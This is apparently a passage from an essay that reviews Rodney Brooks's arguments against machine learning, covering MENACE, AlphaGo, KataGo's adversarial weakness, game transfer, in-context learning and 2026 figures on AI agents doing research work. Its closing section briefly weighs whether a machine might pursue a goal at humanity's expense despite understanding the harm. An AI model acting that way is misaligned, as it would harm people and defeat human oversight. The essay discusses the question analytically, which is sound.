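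Brooks also objected that training was becoming too expensive for universities and that its carbon footprint was growing. Chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Specialized chips would help, but people would have to design those too. He wanted to compare the total resources each approach required, including all the human work.

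Sutton's own essay partly supports Brooks. It praises modern vision networks for using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but then advises against building in simple ideas about space or symmetry, and convolution is such an idea. But Brooks treats very different kinds of human work as if they were the same. A phoneme detector for English is of limited use in another language, while convolution works on photographs of almost anything. If engineers can reuse one design across thousands of problems, each problem takes much less ingenuity than before, which is most of what Sutton needs to show.

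### What happened to the human ingenuity

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) later tested the disagreement fairly directly, using a vision network that cuts an image into patches and has to learn most of the spatial relations between them. After training on about 1.3 million images, the network did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million it matched or beat them. Sutton was right that learning could replace most of the built-in geometry, though it took far more data, as Brooks had expected.

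LLMs weaken Brooks's point about labels. In the first and largest stage of training, the next word in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to write one. People did write the text, companies choose which text to use, and later training uses human answers and ratings. But the people who wrote the books and web pages were not encoding knowledge for a learning system, and using their work costs the engineer far less than labelling would.

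Game programs came to need less human input. The original AlphaGo learned partly from games between human experts. In October 2017, less than two months after Brooks's essay, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its designers still supplied the rules and, like Michie, made use of the board's rotations and reflections. AlphaZero, which followed in December, did not use those symmetries and also learned chess and shogi. But games are an unusually favourable case, because the rules provide a perfect learning signal with almost no effort.

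The biggest change since 2019 is that AI agents now do some of the design work themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that better models may not account for all of the rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

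Success also depended heavily on the kind of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. In 2018, Brooks described people doing a job close to monitoring, in which a designer checks whether a network has learned well and, if not, adjusts it and tries again.

Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that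 AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

These results undermine the assumption behind Brooks's reply that people will do whatever design work remains. Sutton had written that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", and agents that run and repair experiments are a step in that direction. People still do much of the work that requires judgment. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment, and when asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights about the first stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

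## What success at one task shows about general ability

Brooks bases the essay's main argument on the fact that children understand rows long before they see tic-tac-toe. They already talk about things in a row, and they know that a row can run across, down or diagonally. One explanation of how to win therefore covers nearly every case, though Brooks allows that a young child may need a separate lesson for when the gap is in the middle of the row. MENACE has no concept of a row, so learning to complete a diagonal in one box doesn't help it complete a vertical line, or even another diagonal, in a different box.

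A child can also learn things about games in general, such as to take a win immediately because the other player's next move may remove the chance. MENACE has no representation of turns, opponents or games, so it can't learn this. Brooks concludes that a fixed structure "stymies generalization", the ability to do well in situations unlike those in training. He adds that it usually rules out meta-learning, or learning how to learn. He applies both conclusions to most machine learning systems of 2017, because training changed their parameters but not their structure.

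Brooks's argument ends with the word "learn", which is what Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, one with many different meanings. Learning to ride a bicycle is very different from learning Latin, and Brooks grants that some unconscious human learning, such as learning to keep one's balance, may resemble MENACE's. But when people hear that a machine has learned to play Go, they imagine a person learning it and credit the machine with everything else that person would have picked up.

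In his next essay, on seven mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) said that people who infer general ability from success at one task confuse performance with competence. His example was software that labels a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say whether a Frisbee is edible or whether a three-month-old could play, but the labelling systems of 2017 couldn't take questions.

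Brooks compares machine learning to human flight. People can fly a quarter of the way around the world without stopping, which few birds can do at all and none can do in a day. But Brooks can't fly across the Charles River on his morning run, as a bird could. The comparison suggests that a machine without a person's other abilities may not have a person's limits either.

This is good advice about drawing conclusions from a single feat, and it doesn't depend on the example of MENACE. The claim that fixed structure prevents transfer needs evidence from systems more advanced than MENACE, which is made of matchboxes.

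### What a shared parameter changes

MENACE is a table whose boxes share no parameters. Most later learning systems use the same parameters in many situations, as Samuel's checkers program already did.

Take a tic-tac-toe program with one weight, *w*. It scores each possible move by counting the lines through that square that hold two of its own marks and are otherwise empty, then multiplying the count by *w*. At first *w* is 0, so every move scores the same. The program happens to complete a diagonal and wins, for a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the rule from the taxi example, the weight becomes

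*w* = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.5

The board has eight lines, and the empty square can be in any of three places on each. One win has therefore taught the program to prefer the winning move in 24 patterns, whatever else is on the board. The same win would have added three beads for that move to one of MENACE's boxes.

The designer of this program supplied the feature, and with it the idea of a row, just as Michie supplied MENACE's rotations. Brooks mentions that large reinforcement learning systems replace the table with a neural network, and says that the steps of the process stay the same. This replacement is the most important change for transfer, because a neural network can learn its own features, and its weights affect its output even in positions that never came up in training.

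Success at one task doesn't guarantee that a network has learned something that will transfer to other tasks. The network can just as easily learn to rely on a detail of its training that is irrelevant to them, so each system needs testing.

### Learning to learn, and the bandwagon

Some networks could already learn how to learn by 2017. Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues had trained one in 2001, and in 2016 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the network plays many rounds on a pair of slot machines with unknown odds, and its input at each round includes its last choice and the resulting reward. It repeats this with thousands of new pairs while training adjusts its weights.

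Researchers then freeze the weights and give the network a pair of machines it has never seen. It tries both and settles on the better one, using a short-term memory of the results. Neither its structure nor its parameters change. The new tasks were very similar to the old ones, so this still falls far short of a child's lesson about games, and Brooks did qualify his claim with "usually". But the result shows that a network with a fixed structure can learn to learn.

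This work also fits badly with Brooks's complaint, in the essay's postscript, that researchers have jumped on a bandwagon. He sorts the field's conference papers into those that prove a slight variation of some technique is optimal under a narrow definition and those that apply a known algorithm to a new problem. He had made a similar complaint in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), where he regretted that lines of research became goals in themselves while people forgot the reasons for them. He recommends Watkins's thesis on Q-learning, most of which discusses how animals and people learn, as a better model.

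Brooks may have been right about the crowding, but his claim that it was producing so little came at an unlucky time. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, had appeared two months earlier.

### A different Go board

Brooks offers two pieces of evidence from more advanced systems. The first comes from a visit to DeepMind in June 2017, when he asked how AlphaGo would have done if the board had changed from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. He thought the human champions would have adapted and still played well. His hosts laughed and told him that their program would have failed even on an 18 by 18 board.

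They knew the program, so they were probably right, but part of the reason was ordinary engineering. The network that evaluated AlphaGo's positions had a layer with separate weights for each point of a 19 by 19 board, so it worked only on boards of that size.

KataGo, a later open-source program, has no such restriction. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes its main training run, in which it played 4.2 million games against itself over 19 days. A single network learned to play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. The project also offers a version for boards up to 29 by 29, although its standard networks have trained on nothing larger than 19 by 19.

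*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a stranger weakness in KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo's network could compete with top professionals even without looking ahead. Researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it, and that opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer be saved. Human experts learned the method and used it unaided to beat strong programs. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them.

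KataGo's failure to see that the ring was in danger supports Brooks much better than the 18 by 18 board does, because a person as strong as KataGo would have seen it. KataGo had reached superhuman play through millions of games without grasping a basic idea that people would take for granted in a player of that strength.

### Recoloured video games

Brooks's other evidence is his claim, made without citing a study, that some programs learn a video game and then "revert to zero capability" when the colours change or when a block of four identical pixels replaces each pixel.

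Brooks may have had *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) in mind, a paper from that summer by researchers at Vicarious, an AI company. They trained A3C, a leading deep reinforcement learning method, on the standard version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. They then tested it, without further training, on versions in which they had moved or replaced objects but had not recoloured or enlarged anything. The table gives average scores.

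| Altered version | A3C, image only | A3C, also given object positions | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Vicarious's own system, the Schema Network, learned small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and used them to plan its moves. Raising the paddle doesn't change those rules. People also helped the system by giving it a list of objects instead of a raw image, though A3C benefited little from similar information.

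Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so their comparison can't show how much each change lowered its score. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) does give a standard score for a version of Space Invaders. When the researchers raised the bunkers by 3%, A3C's score fell from 44.2 to 34.5, while random play scored about −9. That is a real loss for such a trivial change, but A3C's capability was still far from zero.

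*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reported a result closer to Brooks's description. An agent that had scored over 400 points at Breakout scored at most 3 after visual changes that a human player would ignore, so Brooks was right that these programs' performance could collapse.

In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind had already run a test that bears on whether fixed structure was to blame. They trained networks on one version of Pong and then on others with a black or white background, a shrunken image or a flipped screen. They measured the average score during the second round of training as a percentage of what a new network achieved from scratch. The result was 35% when they retrained only the output layer and 181% when they let every weight change. The layout of the network was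 the same in both cases, and the second network clearly carried over something useful from the first game.

The Breakout researchers, however, found that retraining took at least as long as starting again, and in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018) a network already trained on Pong failed to learn a version with inverted colours. Earlier training can evidently help or hurt, even when the structure stays the same.

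What the system sees in training seems to matter more. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues improved play on unfamiliar levels of simple arcade games by shifting, turning and cropping the image before the network received it. This front-end processing is much like Michie's and supports Brooks's point about design. Varied training also helps. OpenAI researchers found in 2019 that agents might need as many as 10,000 different levels of a game before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. MENACE likewise did best after training against the opponent that gave it the widest range of games.

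By November 2025 DeepMind had an agent, SIMA 2, that could follow instructions in commercial video games it had never trained on, though it still struggled with long tasks. It was built on Gemini, an LLM, so it started with a great deal of knowledge from outside games.

### New tasks with fixed parameters

The main challenge to Brooks's argument about structure is in-context learning, a trained model's ability to learn a new task from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. For example, if the prompt lists "tok, kot", then "lar, ral", then "bim", an LLM can continue with "mib", although nobody has trained it on these made-up words.

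At each layer, the network combines information from different parts of the prompt, so the numbers it computes for "bim" depend on the two finished pairs before it. Those numbers determine the next word. The pairs act as temporary training data. With a different prompt, the same weights would carry out a different task. The GPT-3 paper made this widely known in 2020. In one of its tests, the model used an invented word correctly in a sentence after being given its definition.

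If tic-tac-toe were reversed so that three in a row lost, MENACE would keep making rows until enough defeats had removed the beads for those moves. An LLM can read the new rule in one sentence and apply it on its next move.

A model that can state a rule correctly may still fail to follow it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with altered rules, such as arithmetic in base nine and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 usually showed that it had understood the change, but it did much worse than on the ordinary versions. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the experiment is still a useful example.

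Brooks's premise still holds for LLMs, since people fix the network's connections before training and using the model does not change its parameters. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because the network can build a temporary description of a new problem from the prompt. An LLM agent can even create the trip folder and the Chicago subfolder from his email example. However, it keeps no memory of them after the session ends unless it has saved a record, whereas a person learns continually.

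### One model, many tasks

In 2017 people could reasonably assume that a program that did one impressive thing could do little else. In late 2026 a single general model can write software, prove new theorems, carry out long tasks as an agent, and answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee photo.

Brooks's predictions about code have aged worst. In September 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which was fair at the time. The following July, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, he took a short routine that reverses a list and replaced its helpful names with single letters. One colleague experimented with it and could only guess that it walked down a list. Another stared at the code, guessed that it reversed the list, and confirmed this on paper. Brooks wrote that AI that could read,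 debug and write code was so far off that it was "not even in the same galaxy". He also gave a sensible test, which was that if such a system existed, every programmer would have it in their editing software, and programmers did have such systems there within about five years.

Brooks argues that an exam question can test a human student's much wider knowledge because the student needs that knowledge to answer it, whereas a machine may answer it without that knowledge. In 1961, a program by James Slagle outperformed MIT students at first-year calculus but could do nothing else on the curriculum.

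Today's models are far broader than Slagle's program, so a good result on one task is better evidence about other tasks than it used to be, though still weaker than the same result from a person. OpenAI's agents, for example, are far more reliable at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, and few human engineers would be so uneven. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a job still has to test it on that job.

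### What Brooks says about LLMs

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asks whether he saw LLMs coming and answers "No and yes." On 1 January 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that its key paper had already been published. He was right about both, but he had no idea it would be LLMs.

Brooks is not very impressed with large language models (LLMs). He says they have learned a probability distribution over the next word instead of facts about the world, so they produce something that only sounds like an answer. He once asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions for library calls that did not exist. He expects the successful LLMs of the next decade to have "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and he thinks this will matter more than further training. He gives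 coding assistants as his example of real progress, in a field he calls narrow.

The contrast between facts and probabilities is too sharp. A model that reliably gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has stored that fact in some form. The invented library calls show that the model lacks some facts and can produce plausible nonsense in their place.

Brooks has a stronger case on boxing in, since a coding agent that can run its own code immediately gets an error if it calls a library function that doesn't exist. But training has also done a great deal, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is distantly related to adding beads after a win. The best coding assistants also now run on general models, so it is hard to dismiss their success as narrow.

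Much of Brooks's scepticism concerns how fast technology spreads, which is a separate question from what it can do. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people confuse four speeds:

- New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can appear almost overnight.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more, even for software.
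- Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment.

When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples.

Brooks's best example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk about one that drove on a German motorway, and the robotaxis he rides in San Francisco are still a tiny share of the city's cars. LLMs are a harder case for him, because OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its launch. He could fairly answer that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one.

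Brooks's forecasts often mix the question of what AI systems can do with the question of how quickly people will adopt them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that we are not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. Both claims could remain true for years because companies and laboratories change slowly, even if the programs could already do most of the work. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks an ability.

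### Does this make AI safe?

Brooks has long used these arguments against fears about AI. He stated the connection in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015), and in December 2017 he argued that AI is not so uniquely powerful that it needs special control. The machine learning essay gives his position limited support. If people overrate a system because it has "learned" something, they may also overrate what it could do by itself.

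But a system can be dangerous without learning like a person, as long as it has enough ability in the areas that matter. Gaps in its other abilities can make it more dangerous, as when a game-playing program plays very well until someone finds a position it misjudges. Brooks's reassurance also relied on human-level AI being far off. In 2018 he expected it to take hundreds of years, and much of what he then considered remote has already happened.

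One of Brooks's arguments conflicts with his own warning. In the essay on seven mistakes, he dismisses the idea of a machine that pursues a goal at humanity's expense. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the problems it was causing. Brooks has given good reasons not to expect this of a machine, even though it would be natural to expect it of a person. And even a machine that did understand the harm might not be trained to avoid it.
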